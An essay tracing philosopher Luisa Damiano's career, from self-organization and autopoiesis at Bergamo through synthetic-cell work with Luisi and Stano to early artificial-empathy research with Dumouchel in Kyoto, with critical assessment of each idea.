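# Luisa Damiano: a career from the epistemology of complex systems to social robotics

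## Training at Bergamo and the study of self-organization, to 2009

Luisa Damiano is an Italian philosopher of science who studies how scientists explain life and mind, especially what they learn by building models of them. She is full professor of logic and philosophy of science at IULM University in Milan, where she directs the PhD School for Communication Studies and co-directs CRiSiCo, a research centre on complex systems. Her early work, up to a 2009 book, was about self-organization, the formation of order in a system through interactions among its parts, without an external plan.

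Fondazione Bassetti (2008), a Milan foundation that works on responsibility in innovation, published a short biography of Damiano that lists a PhD in Anthropology and Epistemology of Complexity but gives no university, year or supervisor. Her later public biographies also omit these details, and none mentions a first degree. The university was very probably Bergamo, which ran a doctoral school of exactly that name, connected to a research centre, CE.R.CO., with which Damiano was collaborating by 2008. Gianluca Bocchi, a philosopher of science, was coordinating the school's teaching between 2002 and 2004, according to Università di Palermo's *Curriculum sintetico di Gianluca Bocchi*, so her doctorate most likely dates from between the early 2000s and 2008.

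The Italian education ministry and the university had backed CE.R.CO. as a centre of excellence for anthropology, and Bocchi's courses there ranged from evolution and human origins to cultural diversity and national identity. The other central figure was the philosopher Mauro Ceruti, who directed both the doctoral school and CE.R.CO. at Bergamo (Università di Foggia, *Cerimonia di conferimento della Laurea honoris causa*, 2024). Ceruti later moved to IULM, where he ran the PhD school and complexity centre that Damiano now helps to run.

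Damiano remained connected to Bergamo. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) describes her as a research fellow there who had just founded a research group with Bocchi. A biography at CERN, the physics laboratory, written after she had taken a post in Messina, still places that group within CE.R.CO.

### What "complexity" meant at Bergamo

Bocchi and Ceruti came to the subject through Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who traced human knowledge, including logic and mathematics, to biological roots. Both earned philosophy degrees in Milan under Ludovico Geymonat with theses that dealt with Piaget. They published a joint book on him in 1981 and held research posts in the same group at the University of Geneva. Their programme took its name from a 1984 conference in Milan, *La sfida della complessità* ("The challenge of complexity"), and a volume of essays published under the same title the next year.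 Castellana (2023), in *Il volto della complessità-sfinge*, dates the epistemology of complexity from that volume.

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, here mostly of how sciences produce it and what their concepts assume. The two philosophers thought that late twentieth-century science had undermined an older ideal of scientific knowledge. On that ideal, someone who knew the laws of nature and the present state of every particle could calculate the future, and the scientist's own position made no difference to the result. They could cite the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who studied systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium. In such a system, a tiny chance fluctuation can grow and determine which of several patterns the system forms. They could also cite the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who argued that species stay much the same over long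 periods and then change abruptly. Understanding cases like these requires knowing their history, including its accidents. Bocchi's CV at Università di Palermo describes "complexity" as a convenient summary of a set of assumptions about change, the relation between subject and world, and the place of time and narrative in science.

In a passage that the rector of the Università di Foggia quoted, Ceruti grants that complexity is not the kind of notion that physics and biology traditionally use and that it can take on a wide range of meanings. He prefers to explain it from the Latin *plectere*, to weave, with the simple woven once and the complex several times. A reviewer in the online magazine Doppiozero calls it an orientation, a way of taking responsibility for one's own position as a knower. An orientation is hard to test, but Damiano's early work took up one strand of the programme, the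 research on self-organization, which had definite models to examine.

### Self-organization, autopoiesis and the link between life and cognition

The usual illustration of self-organization is a pan of oil heated evenly from below. Past a certain temperature difference between bottom and top, the oil begins to circulate in regular cells, often hexagonal. The pattern forms without a template, as warm oil rises, cool oil sinks, and each parcel pushes on its neighbours.

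Damiano was interested in how this idea was extended to brains and then to whole organisms. She and Ceruti later told this history at length in *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* (Ceruti and Damiano, 2018). The article begins with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 modelled the neuron as a unit that either fires or does not fire, according to a logical rule applied to the signals it receives. With the right wiring, a network of such units can do what a digital computer does. Many cognitive scientists concluded that the mind works like a program: the senses deliver input, the brain processes symbols and builds an internal picture of the world, and the muscles carry out the resulting plan.

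McCulloch himself soon saw that genes could not specify every connection among the brain's neurons, which he numbered at about ten billion. An animal can inherit only a general scheme, and the rest has to form through chance and experience. Unlike a computer, whose builder decides its wiring, a brain wires itself while it is already dealing with a body and its surroundings. Heinz von Foerster, who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in the late 1950s, extended this idea from the brain to the whole living body.

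Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, then dropped the computer altogether. In the 1970s they coined the word autopoiesis ("self-production") for a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. Their formal definition describes a network of processes that produces components. These components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and they must make it a concrete unit in space, with an inside and an outside.

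A living cell meets both conditions. It takes in nutrients, and its enzymes turn some of them into lipids, the fatty molecules that line up to form the cell's membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together. Without it, they would drift apart and the reactions, including lipid production, would stop. The hexagons in the oil fail this test because the pan supplies the boundary and the circulation does not make any oil. A car factory also fails because it makes cars, not factories.

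The cell also constantly replaces its molecules yet remains the same cell. Maturana and Varela therefore distinguished its structure (the particular molecules it has at a given moment) from its organization (the relations among processes that persist while the molecules are replaced).

From here Maturana and Varela went on to a much bolder claim, that to live is already to know. They argued, roughly, that a cell stays alive only as long as it compensates for what happens to it by adjusting its own chemistry. The effect of an outside event depends on how the cell works. Sugar, for example, is food only for a bacterium that can metabolize it. An outside event disturbs the cell, and the cell's own response, rather than the event itself, gives the disturbance a meaning for the cell's survival. As they put it, "Autopoietic machines do not have inputs or outputs." On their view, a system that treats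 parts of its surroundings as helpful or harmful, and acts accordingly, is doing in a minimal form what cognition is for, and so "brings forth a world".

One can accept each of these steps except the last. Calling a bacterium's chemistry cognition may only stretch the word, and that chemistry is very different from a person doing long division. Ceruti and Damiano acknowledge that Maturana and Varela argued strongly that their theory could explain human cognition but did not model it in their work together. Varela tried on his own, and in 1979 he relaxed the definition so that the processes no longer had to be metabolic. Any network of processes counted as autonomous if the processes depended on one another to continue and marked off a recognizable unit. He could then describe the nervous system, and even a short-lived group of synchronized neurons, in the same terms as a cell.

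The result was a radical form of embodied cognition, the view that cognition depends on the body and its interaction with the world, not only on computation in the head. *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* describes such a mind as one that "integrates the current state of the entire organism" as it deals with its environment. Varela called his own version enaction. In one of his examples, you put your hand in your pocket and find that your wallet is not there. You stop, your mood shifts, and you are suddenly ready to hurry back to the shop where you must have left it. On Varela's account, a new coalition of neurons has formed across distant areas of the brain, along with a new readiness to act and a new experience of your situation.

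Von Foerster and Varela had links to Bergamo through Ceruti. Von Foerster had written the preface to one of Ceruti's books in 1986, and Varela the preface to another in 1989. Castellana reports that Damiano was still drawing on Varela's preface in 2023, when she based an essay on its idea of "creative prediction". The essay was for a volume she edited with Francesco Bellusci to mark Ceruti's retirement.

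### "Unità in dialogo"

A chapter with Ceruti came first, in 2008. The Università di Messina publication list gives it a title that translates as "Knowledge of knowledge and complexity: Varela's epistemological proposal for the cognitive sciences". "Knowledge of knowledge" describes a loop in which scientists use their own cognition to study cognition, so their findings about knowing should also apply to their own work. Damiano used the phrase again in the title of a 2021 publication, and the loop is the best starting point for understanding her book.

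Bruno Mondadori published Damiano's *Unità in dialogo* ("Units in dialogue") in May 2009, with a preface by Bocchi and Ceruti. According to the publisher's summary, human beings are not calculators that receive information, process it and encode outside reality within themselves. On this view, cognitive science should replace the computer, an engineer's scheme, with the self-organizing system as its model of the mind, and every science should adopt a new epistemology and practise scientific knowledge as "dialogue".

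Because of the loop, a theory of the mind has consequences for how a chemist works. If organisms give events their meaning through their own activity, then so do scientists, and no scientist observes nature from a neutral standpoint. Someone who describes a cell as a device for turning inputs into outputs has already adopted the observer's point of view, because "input" is a category that belongs to the person with the instruments. Damiano's chapter headings on autopoiesis outline an alternative. Researchers imagine themselves in "the space of the other", construct the system's internal point of view, even out the balance of power between observer and observed, and arrive at what she calls a description of coordination. For a bacterium that swims towards sugar, this would presumably mean asking what the sugar means to the bacterium and describing how the bacterium and its surroundings keep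 changing each other.

"Dialogue" is a strained metaphor for the study of cells, since a cell cannot object to what a biologist writes about it. The metaphor fits people better, and the second half of the book moves towards them through mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform the same action. Damiano connects these neurons with an "interindividual" subject, a unit that emerges between individuals. That is a strong reading of the neurophysiology, because the recordings show only that one brain responds to what another body does. Recordings from single cells cannot settle whether two people who respond to each other in this way form a new cognitive unit. By the time the book came out, Damiano was already studying empathy in Kyoto, where such exchanges between partners were the main subject.

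### Co-emergence

Damiano then brought the argument together under the term "co-emergence" in two articles. One of them, *Vita, cognizione e scienza come processi di co-emergenza* (2011), reconstructs how the self-organization tradition came to treat life, cognition and science as processes, and proposes that the three accounts converge in this notion. Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack, such as life in a cell whose individual molecules are not alive. The prefix suggests that several things arise together and shape one another, as a cell's membrane and metabolism do, or an organism and the world that matters to it. In science, the things that arise together would be the researcher's concepts and the object they pick out.

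The English article, *Co-emergences in life and science* (2012), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, is more exact. Damiano observes that writers on emergence often neglect the difference between two problems. The theoretical problem is to build models that explain how emergent properties arise. The epistemological problem is to justify accepting a description in terms of emergence as scientific, since a sceptic will suspect that "emergent" is just a label for whatever researchers cannot yet derive from the parts. Damiano finds an answer to both problems in the early studies of self-organization, and recommends that biologists combine an emergentist conception of life with an emergentist conception of science.

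The article makes a smaller claim than the 2009 book, in which Damiano called on all the sciences to change their ways. It offers one group of biologists a way to make their position consistent. Consistency is worth having, but it is not evidence for the position. An emergentist philosophy of science naturally supports emergentist biology, and a reductionist could combine a philosophy and a biology just as consistently. Damiano pursued the wider ambition elsewhere. In *The Enactive Mind* (2013) she applied the same ideas to teaching, describing cognition as the joint construction of a shared world and the teacher as someone who asks "legitimate questions", von Foerster's term for questions whose answers the asker does not already know.

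### The computational reply

Defenders of the computer model have a good answer that does not require them to think bodies are unimportant. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* summarizes the traditional position that researchers can study what function a mind performs separately from the procedure that performs it, and both separately from the physical material. Addition is the same function on an abacus and on a phone. A psychologist can work out the rules by which children add, and predict their mistakes, without knowing how neurons carry out those rules. Cognitive science has made progress this way without waiting for neurobiology. In the late 1960s, philosophers generalized the idea as multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in very different physical systems.

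A computationalist can also accept nearly everything that Maturana and Varela say about the cell. Even if cells make themselves and brains wire themselves, a network that has wired itself may still compute. Artificial neural networks, which descend from the 1943 model, acquire their connections through training, without a programmer choosing each one, and they hold conversations and write software without a metabolism. People also think about absent things that are not disturbing them, as when they plan next year's holiday or look for the largest prime number below a hundred. Internal representations explain this easily, but it is much harder to explain in terms of disturbance and compensation.

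Ceruti and Damiano reply that the computer model brings back the old division of mind from body in a new vocabulary. Once the mind is treated as software that can run on any hardware, the body becomes a mere container with sensors and motors. This description is fair, but a computationalist may accept the consequence, since a program that can run on many machines is not therefore immaterial. Their own approach lacks a working example. They want researchers to model the body's self-producing organization in actual chemistry, and they concede that a full model of this kind currently appears out of reach. The computational approach therefore has the stronger record on human reasoning. The case for the self-organizing model is strongest for the simplest living things, which Damiano was already studying with Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Rome, which was trying to define minimal life and to build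 it.

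## Work with Pier Luigi Luisi on defining and building simple life, from 2007

Pier Luigi Luisi (1938–2025) was an Italian chemist who spent much of his career trying to build the simplest possible living cell. From 1970 he worked at ETH, the technical university in Zurich, first on enzymes and later on the origin of life. With Varela he developed "chemical autopoiesis", the attempt to turn the theory of self-producing systems into laboratory chemistry. According to Hochkoeppler, Giustini and colleagues (2026), in *Pier Luigi Luisi (1938–2025)*, he moved to Rome in 2003 and continued the work at Roma Tre university.

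Luisi's Origins of Life group wanted to make a synthetic cell, a simplified cell-like structure assembled from molecules, to study what the simplest life requires. A European project called SynthCells supported the research. The group planned to enclose DNA, enzymes and other biological parts in a vesicle, a tiny water-filled bag of fatty molecules.

By 2007 Damiano was listing Roma Tre's biology department as a second affiliation alongside Bergamo. Damiano worked on what should count as success when a group tries to make something alive, a question the group has to decide and no experiment can settle on its own. In a 2008 paper included in the Università di Messina publication list, Damiano and Luisi connected death with "autopoietic negemergence", presumably the disappearance of life as an emergent property once self-production stops.

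### The trouble with lists of properties

*Theoretical and Artificial Construction of the Living* (Bich and Damiano, 2007) laid the groundwork for Damiano's work with Luisi. It answers a question about whether life simpler than ours could exist, in which life was characterized by metabolism, self-reproduction and evolvability (the capacity to evolve). Her co-author Leonardo Bich, a philosopher of biology, was also working at CE.R.CO. in Bergamo.

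Bich and Damiano object that drawing up such a list requires already knowing which things are alive, because one has to pick out organisms to see what they share and to judge when the list is complete. A list is also the wrong target for someone who wants to build life, because a device could show every behaviour on it and still work nothing like an organism.

Reproduction and evolution are also weak as defining properties because both presuppose an individual that reproduces, so the first organism must have been alive before either could begin. Luisi makes the same point in *What is life for science?* by noting that a good aeroplane flies, but "it flies" does not explain what an aeroplane is. He adds that babies are alive and cannot reproduce. Metabolism comes closer to defining life, but a collection of chemical reactions is not yet an organism, and a definition must still explain how the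 reactions hold together as one individual.

Bich and Damiano instead propose defining life by describing a mechanism that would produce it. They open with a remark by Maturana: "If you want to explain lightning, you must provide a mechanism that generates it." They set out to explain the cell, since it is the smallest living unit and all organisms are made of cells. The mechanism must account for how a cell keeps remaking its own components and membrane.

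A closed chain of processes, an idea Bich and Damiano take from Piaget, would do this. Each process sets off another until the chain returns to its start, so the cycle as a whole regenerates itself. This brings them back to Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis, which they now treat as a guide for construction.

The guide leaves the materials open, since if life depends on how components relate to one another, it need not contain DNA or any other particular molecule found on Earth. Bich and Damiano nevertheless rejected computers as a medium for life, because a computer's program is separate from the machine that runs it, whereas an enzyme both does a cell's work and is one of the products of that work. They preferred Luisi's project because it used real molecules, but warned that enclosing reactions in a bag gives them a closed boundary without showing that they renew one another,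 which researchers would still have to demonstrate.

The constructive definition is still partly circular, a problem Bich and Damiano also found in lists. They choose the cell as their model because everybody already counts cells as alive, and Gayon (2010), in *Defining Life*, argues that scientists, like everyone else, recognize life mainly by intuition. But the definition gives them a mechanism to look for in an unfamiliar chemistry, without asking how closely the result resembles a bacterium.

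### The 2010 redefinition

Damiano and Luisi (2010), in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, then revised the definition. They began with simple observations about living things, like those in Luisi's own account. A cell can keep rebuilding itself only while it receives nutrients and energy from outside, so producing itself already involves interacting with its surroundings.

Maturana and Varela's formal definition of autopoiesis covers the network and the boundary but not the system's surroundings, and critics, including Luisi, had asked whether autopoiesis was enough for life. In 2004 Luisi and the philosopher Michel Bitbol compared a micro-organism with a vesicle that takes up material for its own growth, and concluded that autopoiesis was necessary for life but not sufficient.

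Damiano and Luisi reformulated the definition to take in some of the criticism. In outline, a living system produces and maintains itself through a network of processes inside a boundary that it makes, and keeps regenerating that network through cognitive interactions with its environment. They present the role of cognition as implicit in the original definition, and write that life, as self-production, "is a process of cognitive coupling with the environment".

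Damiano and Luisi explained the idea of coupling in a joint article, *The Santiago school*, for the online magazine Meer. The cell compensates for outside disturbances, as Maturana and Varela had argued, and its activity in turn alters its surroundings. The two call the cell's self-regulation in this process cognition.

The same article repeats Maturana's view that cognition is what an organism does and is "not a defining condition of life", because autopoiesis is sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 definition. Unless cognition follows automatically from autopoiesis, in which case the added clause only spells out a consequence, the clause changes which things count as alive.

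### A vesicle as a test case

Luisi's group in Zurich worked with self-reproducing fatty-acid vesicles in the 1990s. A hypothetical vesicle floats in water containing a precursor, a molecule that a reaction at the membrane turns into more membrane. The vesicle cannot regulate what enters or leaves. It grows and may divide when it makes new membrane faster than the old membrane breaks down, stays the same size when the two rates match, and decays when the precursor runs out.

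Luisi reports three criteria for autopoiesis that Varela proposed late in his career. The system must produce its own boundary, its reactions must regenerate its components, and the system must produce that network of reactions. The vesicle meets the first criterion, and it meets the second because it has hardly any components besides its boundary. The third is more doubtful because the vesicle's "network" is a single reaction. On a generous reading, the vesicle is autopoietic. It would then be alive by the original definition, which few biologists would accept.

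Under the 2010 definition, whether the vesicle is alive depends on what "cognitive" requires. The vesicle exchanges matter with its surroundings, and its growth varies with the supply. If that is enough, it is still alive. But if a cognitive interaction requires self-regulation, as the Meer article suggests, the vesicle does not meet the definition, because it does nothing to offset a shortage.

*The embodied transcendental* describes a model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, a simulated membrane whose components decay and leave holes. Reactions inside produce repair molecules, which plug a hole if they happen to touch its edge. The structure survives while the holes are few and small and collapses otherwise. It satisfies the conditions for autopoiesis and compensates for damage, but Bourgine and Stewart used it to argue against equating autopoiesis with cognition.

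Bich later drew a distinction that handles both cases. Bich and Damiano (2012), in *Life, Autonomy and Cognition*, had counted cognition among the universal properties of life. Bich (2020), in *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology*, considers it too broad to call every interaction that an organism survives cognitive, since this would include digesting food. He does not count it as cognition when a disturbance spreads through a system's network and the reactions adjust to one another until the whole is stable again. He reserves the term for systems with a dedicated mechanism that detects a condition and switches the rest of the system to a different way of working.

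The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, normally keeps its genes for digesting lactose switched off. When lactose arrives, a substance made from it switches these genes on, and the cell starts to produce the enzymes it needs. The membrane with holes has no comparable mechanism. Bich's criterion therefore gives the intuitive answer for both the vesicle and the bacterium, and it gives experimenters a specific mechanism to look for. It also means that self-production alone is not enough for cognition.

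Many readers will feel that "cognition" is the wrong word even for the bacterium. Damiano and Luisi's best reply is that they use it in a minimal sense. They write in Meer that an amoeba in a sugar gradient "does not 'know' anything about environment or nutrients". It compensates for disturbances, and an observer describes this as looking for food. If they are only defining a technical term, there is little to object to. But Luisi also writes that "the same basic mechanism is operative" from the flagella of microbes to the brain. That is a claim about nature, which a definition cannot establish. It needs evidence that human thinking develops out of this kind of self-maintenance.

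### Understanding by building

Damiano and her co-authors describe the construction of such systems as "understanding by building", a method that Ceruti and Damiano trace to forerunners of cybernetics in the early twentieth century. A researcher proposes a mechanism for a natural process, specifies it in enough detail to build, then builds it and checks whether the process appears. This method complements the usual one of taking things apart, which can identify a cell's molecules without showing how they work together. Damiano also applied the method to robots, as experiments on human sociality.

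A failed construction can reveal something the hypothesis left out, but a successful one proves only that the mechanism can produce the process, and nature may use a different mechanism. For example, some oil droplets follow a chemical gradient much as bacteria do. Bich points out that such a droplet runs on fuel it already carries and that its movement does nothing to keep it in existence. A bacterium, however, steers with a signalling pathway and finds nutrients that keep it alive.

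In 2011 Damiano proposed a way to judge such models with Antoine Hiolle and Lola Cañamero, who worked on robots and emotion. They assessed separately whether a model reproduces a behaviour and whether it reproduces the organization that generates that behaviour in nature. The droplet reproduces the behaviour well, but not the organization.

### Synthetic cells that signal to bacteria

*Chemical communication between synthetic and natural cells* (Rampioni, Messina and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to signalling. The team wanted a synthetic cell to send a chemical message to a living bacterium. Damiano was a co-author, as was Pasquale Stano, a chemist at Roma Tre who became her main collaborator on synthetic cells.

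Many bacteria coordinate their behaviour by releasing and responding to small molecules. The team chose N-acyl-homoserine lactones, a class of these signals that passes through membranes unaided. The synthetic cell would therefore not need a membrane receptor or pump, proteins that are difficult to make inside a vesicle.

To build the sender, the team would emulsify a solution of biomolecules in oil, so that each water droplet acquired a layer of fatty molecules. The droplets would then pass into water and pick up a second layer. Each resulting vesicle would contain a gene for the enzyme that makes the signal, the raw materials for the signal, and a purified set of *E. coli* components that reads genes and makes proteins. Yutetsu Kuruma of the University of Tokyo supplied this set, known as the PURE system.

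For the receiver, the team disabled a bacterium's gene for making the signal, so that the bacterium could not trigger its own response, and added genes that made it glow when the signal arrived. They would then measure the light. They also prepared a version with a fluorescent protein, because they expected the synthetic cells' signal to be weak and to reach only nearby bacteria, whose response might be missed in a measurement of the whole culture.

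By 2013 most of the parts worked separately. Some vesicles made a green fluorescent protein, which showed that the protein-making machinery functioned inside them. Vesicles also survived for four hours in a bacterial culture. The altered bacteria glowed in response to vesicles in which the researchers had placed the signal, but did not respond to empty ones. A synthetic cell had yet to make the signal itself, and Rampioni and colleagues called their design "not yet proved". Rampioni's team, including Kuruma, reported in 2018 that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had responded to a signal that synthetic cells produced.

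Another group, Lentini, Mansy and colleagues, had already achieved two-way communication with the marine bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*. Their synthetic cells detected a signal from the bacteria and replied with another. The group estimated how lifelike these cells were by using communication among the bacteria themselves as the standard. The activity of 175 bacterial genes differed from that standard when the synthetic cells could not reply, compared with 107 when they could. The group took this 39 per cent reduction as the degree of "life-likeness".

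Damiano and Stano (2020), in *On the "Life-Likeness" of Synthetic Cells*, welcomed the experiment but rejected the 39 per cent score. The synthetic cells expressed just two genes. A simpler cell might receive its receptor ready-made, and a far more complex one might produce its entire protein-making machinery. If all three sent the same reply, the bacteria would react identically and all three would get the same score. Like Turing's test for machine intelligence, the measure depends only on behaviour, not on what produces it.

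They propose comparing the network inside a synthetic cell with a minimal autopoietic network, and they guess that the result would be below 1 per cent. Their criticism of the 39 per cent figure is convincing, but they do not yet have a replacement for it. As they acknowledge, nobody has specified the reference network or a procedure for comparing it with the cell's network.

Bich also asks whether these exchanges are communication at all. A lion and a gazelle continually adjust to each other during a chase, but the lion's noise does not have the function of making the gazelle run. For Bich, a signal counts as communication if the receiver's response helps maintain the sender. A synthetic cell that does not maintain itself cannot benefit in this way, so he suggests making the living cell the sender and the synthetic cell the receiver.

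The theory in the 2013 paper raises a similar difficulty. Following Maturana and Varela, Rampioni and colleagues describe communication as mutual adjustment between autopoietic systems, but in their experiments only the bacterium is autopoietic. The experiments are therefore good evidence that chemists can build a working signalling channel, but do not yet test the autopoietic theory of cognition.

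### From synthetic biology to artificial intelligence

The 2013 paper ends with the suggestion that synthetic cells could offer a new route to artificial intelligence. Damiano, Stano and Kuruma developed this idea into a programme called SB-AI ("synthetic biology" and "AI"), and brought in other researchers through special issues of journals. An online bibliography, *Luisa Damiano*, shows how the subject widened. The 2016 issue in *BioSystems* was titled "What can synthetic biology offer to artificial intelligence (and vice versa)?" The 2018 issue in *Complex Systems* was about "cross-fertilization" between the fields, and the 2023 issue in *Artificial Life* was about "Biology in AI", covering hardware, software and wetware (models made from chemicals). Damiano (2023) also returned to the theory itself in *Autopoiesis*, part of a *BioSystems* issue on life, cognition and the emergence of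 self and other.

Damiano and Stano (2021), in *A Wetware Embodied AI?*, give the fullest argument for using chemistry. Researchers in embodied AI build robots because they think intelligence depends on a body. But a robot's body imitates an animal's anatomy and movement without producing itself, and autopoietic theory considers self-production essential. Earlier programmes tried to capture self-producing organization in robots or software and, in Damiano and Stano's judgement, had "not yet produced concrete results". A chemical network could in principle make the components that keep it running.

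Their own programme is also mostly a plan. It still needs a version of the theory that chemists can implement, a suitable material and a way to evaluate the result. Damiano and Stano classify current synthetic cells as non-autopoietic, including one that its makers described in 2020 as partially self-regenerating. The special issues and position papers have made the questions clearer, but no synthetic cell has yet displayed the kind of cognition the programme is meant to study.

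Rubin, Roli and colleagues, including Stano and Damiano, published the latest paper on this subject, *Genealogies of organizational closure*, in August 2026, a year after Luisi's death. They trace the idea of a closed chain of processes through logic, cybernetics and biology, and criticize researchers for often confusing it with feedback loops or programs that call themselves. A thermostat, for example, has feedback but does not produce itself as a cell does. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture this self-production, although computers can simulate aspects of it. They use the distinction to question whether adaptive behaviour in AI systems, including large language models, shows that these systems are organized like living things.

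A language model does not make the chips it runs on, which is a good reason to deny that it is alive. A defender of the computer model of mind can agree, because simulating a process was never supposed to be the same as physically carrying it out. To show that a language model also lacks a mind, one would have to establish that cognition requires self-production, which the experiments with synthetic cells have not yet done.

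## Kyoto, Paul Dumouchel and the start of artificial empathy, 2007 to 2014

Damiano went to Kyoto in 2007 as a postdoctoral fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a national research funder, while also working with Luisi's group. Her supervisor was Paul Dumouchel, a Canadian philosopher who taught political philosophy and the philosophy of science at Ritsumeikan University. In Huby and Ervas's *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025), he recalls that Damiano was just finishing her PhD when she applied, so she probably received it in 2006 or 2007. Her project was to "naturalize" empathy, that is, to explain it with scientific theories and experiments.

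Dumouchel already knew the ideas Damiano had studied at Bergamo. He and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy had founded a research centre in Paris, CREA, and worked on self-organizing systems and political philosophy. His dissertation grew out of a paper for a conference on self-organization and Piaget. He also took a good deal from René Girard, a French thinker who argued that people learn what to desire by copying one another. If Girard is right, a theory of society has to start with people who continually influence one another and explain how distinct individuals emerge, rather than start with separate individuals and add their relations afterwards.

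Dumouchel published a book on emotions in 1995. Damiano translated it into Italian in 2008, with a subtitle meaning "Essay on the body and the social", and published an essay about it the next year, according to the Università di Messina list. Dumouchel treats emotions as public events that take shape between people, whereas the usual view treats them as private states with outward signs such as a blush or a raised voice. Suppose someone makes a clumsy remark at dinner and turns red. If the others laugh kindly, the moment becomes shared amusement, and if they go quiet, it becomes shame. What the speaker feels depends on how the others react, and they are reacting to the speaker's face. Damiano and Dumouchel later called this mutual adjustment affective coordination.

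The account fits shame and amusement better than the fear of someone alone in a dark house, or grief hidden so well that nobody responds to it. A defender could say that people learn these emotions in company and keep them when alone. That is plausible, but this claim about how emotions develop is weaker than the claim that emotions are interactions.

On this view, a robot that has no experiences might still be able to take part in emotions, because they arise in exchanges. If emotions were private experiences, such a robot could only fake them.

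### A name for a grant application

Around 2007 Dumouchel noticed that roboticists were building faces that mimicked human expressions. Postdoctoral researchers in Japan could then apply for large government grants if their professor officially managed the project, and he and Damiano decided to try. The topic had to differ from her existing work on empathy. They came up with "artificial empathy", which they thought the government might like, and the government did like it. They used the name for research on robots that interact with people through emotional signals.

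Dumouchel told this story some eighteen years later, but older records support its outline. Fondazione Bassetti described artificial empathy in 2008 as a branch of the empathy project, and IULM University lists two separate JSPS projects, one on empathy and one on artificial empathy. It is less clear that Damiano and Dumouchel were the first to use the phrase. Researchers had been working on machines that simulate empathic responses since the early 1990s, so someone else may well have used it earlier.

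For nearly two years, Damiano and Dumouchel visited robotics laboratories across Japan almost every month. They were interested in social robots, which engineers design to interact with people as social partners, for example in care, therapy or teaching. The machines often broke down, and Dumouchel remembers the researchers who built them explaining that a robot "doesn't want to work today", as if it had moods.

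The roboticists told them that people would accept robots only if they could form some emotional relationship with them. In Dumouchel's opinion, the psychological theories the roboticists cited were flawed and completely at odds with what they were building. When he pointed this out, he found they were not very attached to the theories. They felt they needed to cite an established theory, but they cared about whether the machine worked. This is good evidence that engineers can build an expressive robot without a sound theory of emotion. It does not favour Dumouchel's own theory over the ones he criticized, since the engineers were not using his either.

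### The research diary

Damiano began to publish the results on 3 August 2008, in a research diary on the Bassetti foundation's website. In the opening entry, *Artificial Empathy* (2008), she and Dumouchel explain that a useful discussion of the ethics has to start from what researchers are building and what they want it for. They also predict that artificial agents could change the world more deeply than the internet or the mobile phone did, because the agents would be new partners to talk to rather than new ways for people to talk to each other.

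They then set out three questions:

- When engineers try to generate emotions and empathy between people and machines, are they simulating something or creating it? They compare the difference to that between a very sophisticated puppet and an independent agent.
- Are emotions and empathy human characteristics that machines imitate, or do they appear in the interaction itself, so that machines will change them?
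- At what point does an imitation of human behaviour become "the real thing"?

Damiano and Dumouchel suggest that simulation and creation may differ only in degree. Their questions already lean towards Dumouchel's view. They do not ask here whether the robot feels anything, which someone who thinks of emotions as feelings would want to know first.

In September they published the fifteen questions they put to roboticists, also on the Fondazione Bassetti site. They asked, for instance, whether a machine has to imitate human behaviour to provoke an emotional response, and whether it matters that a person is controlling it. They also asked whether empathy between a person and a machine would be a fiction, a simulation of human empathy or a relation of its own kind.

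### The visit to ATR

Damiano's first laboratory report describes a visit to ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, on 26 January. She gives no year, but it was almost certainly 2008, because she came to Japan only in 2007 and the foundation's *Roboethics* blog dates the report to 4 August 2008. Her host was Takayuki Kanda, who worked on "communication robots" for stations, hospitals, reception desks and homes. Kanda thought that a robot's body was the key to emotional interaction with people, an idea close to the embodied view of cognition that Damiano had brought from Bergamo.

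ATR's Robovie was about the size of a child, with large, expressive eyes that followed a person's gaze and arms that it moved in time with its partner. It seemed to recognize people and remember earlier meetings, and Damiano found talking to it as simple and pleasant as talking to a small child. She reported for Fondazione Bassetti that most of this was a kind of fiction. Each person received a radio badge on first meeting the robot, which then identified the badge. A remote human operator controlled the robot's coordinated movements and its side of the conversation. The most autonomous version, which looked like a robotic girl, took a daily walk through the offices by itself and could say a few very simple phrases.

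Damiano argued from the badges that the ability to recognize people belonged more to the system made up of the robot and its modified surroundings than to the robot itself. Dumouchel made the same shift from the individual to the relation in his account of emotions. In practice, a hospital or school that wanted such robots would have to hand out transmitters, clear away obstacles and become a "robot friendly" place. Some of this has dated, since cameras can now recognize faces and language models can hold a conversation without a hidden operator. The badges can also be explained more simply as a workaround for a recognition problem the engineers could not yet solve, and calling the result a relational ability makes it sound like a discovery.

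Kanda then took the visitors, without warning, into an office where an android, a robot made to look human, sat waiting with a gloomy expression. It was a copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Its slight, constant movements kept them from realizing at once that it was a machine. Both felt puzzled and uneasy, as if they were with a person who was somehow abnormal and a little threatening, and the feeling lasted after they understood what it was.

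The android could not leave its chair, which supplied the compressed air that gave it its shape. It could move only its hands and face, reproducing the expressions of an operator in another room. From his office at Osaka University, Ishiguro used it to deal with ATR staff, and Kanda described it as a sort of telephone.

Roboticists call this unease the "uncanny valley" effect, in which a robot disturbs people because it looks almost but not quite human. The evidence here is anecdotal, since only two philosophers were startled, and the lack of warning must have contributed to their reaction. The episode does show that an emotional response to a machine can persist even when people know it is a machine, so telling them the truth may not stop them reacting. It is no evidence that the android had emotions. A human operator supplied its expressions, so we can also learn little from it about what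 an independent machine could do.

### The Kyoto workshop on robots in health care

On 24 January 2009, Damiano, Dumouchel and their colleague Yoko Matsubara held a workshop at Ritsumeikan on technology and empathy in health care. Damiano dates it to 2008 in a later biographical note, but the diary is the better source because it covered the event within weeks. Damiano and Dumouchel organized a second edition in Bergamo in 2010.

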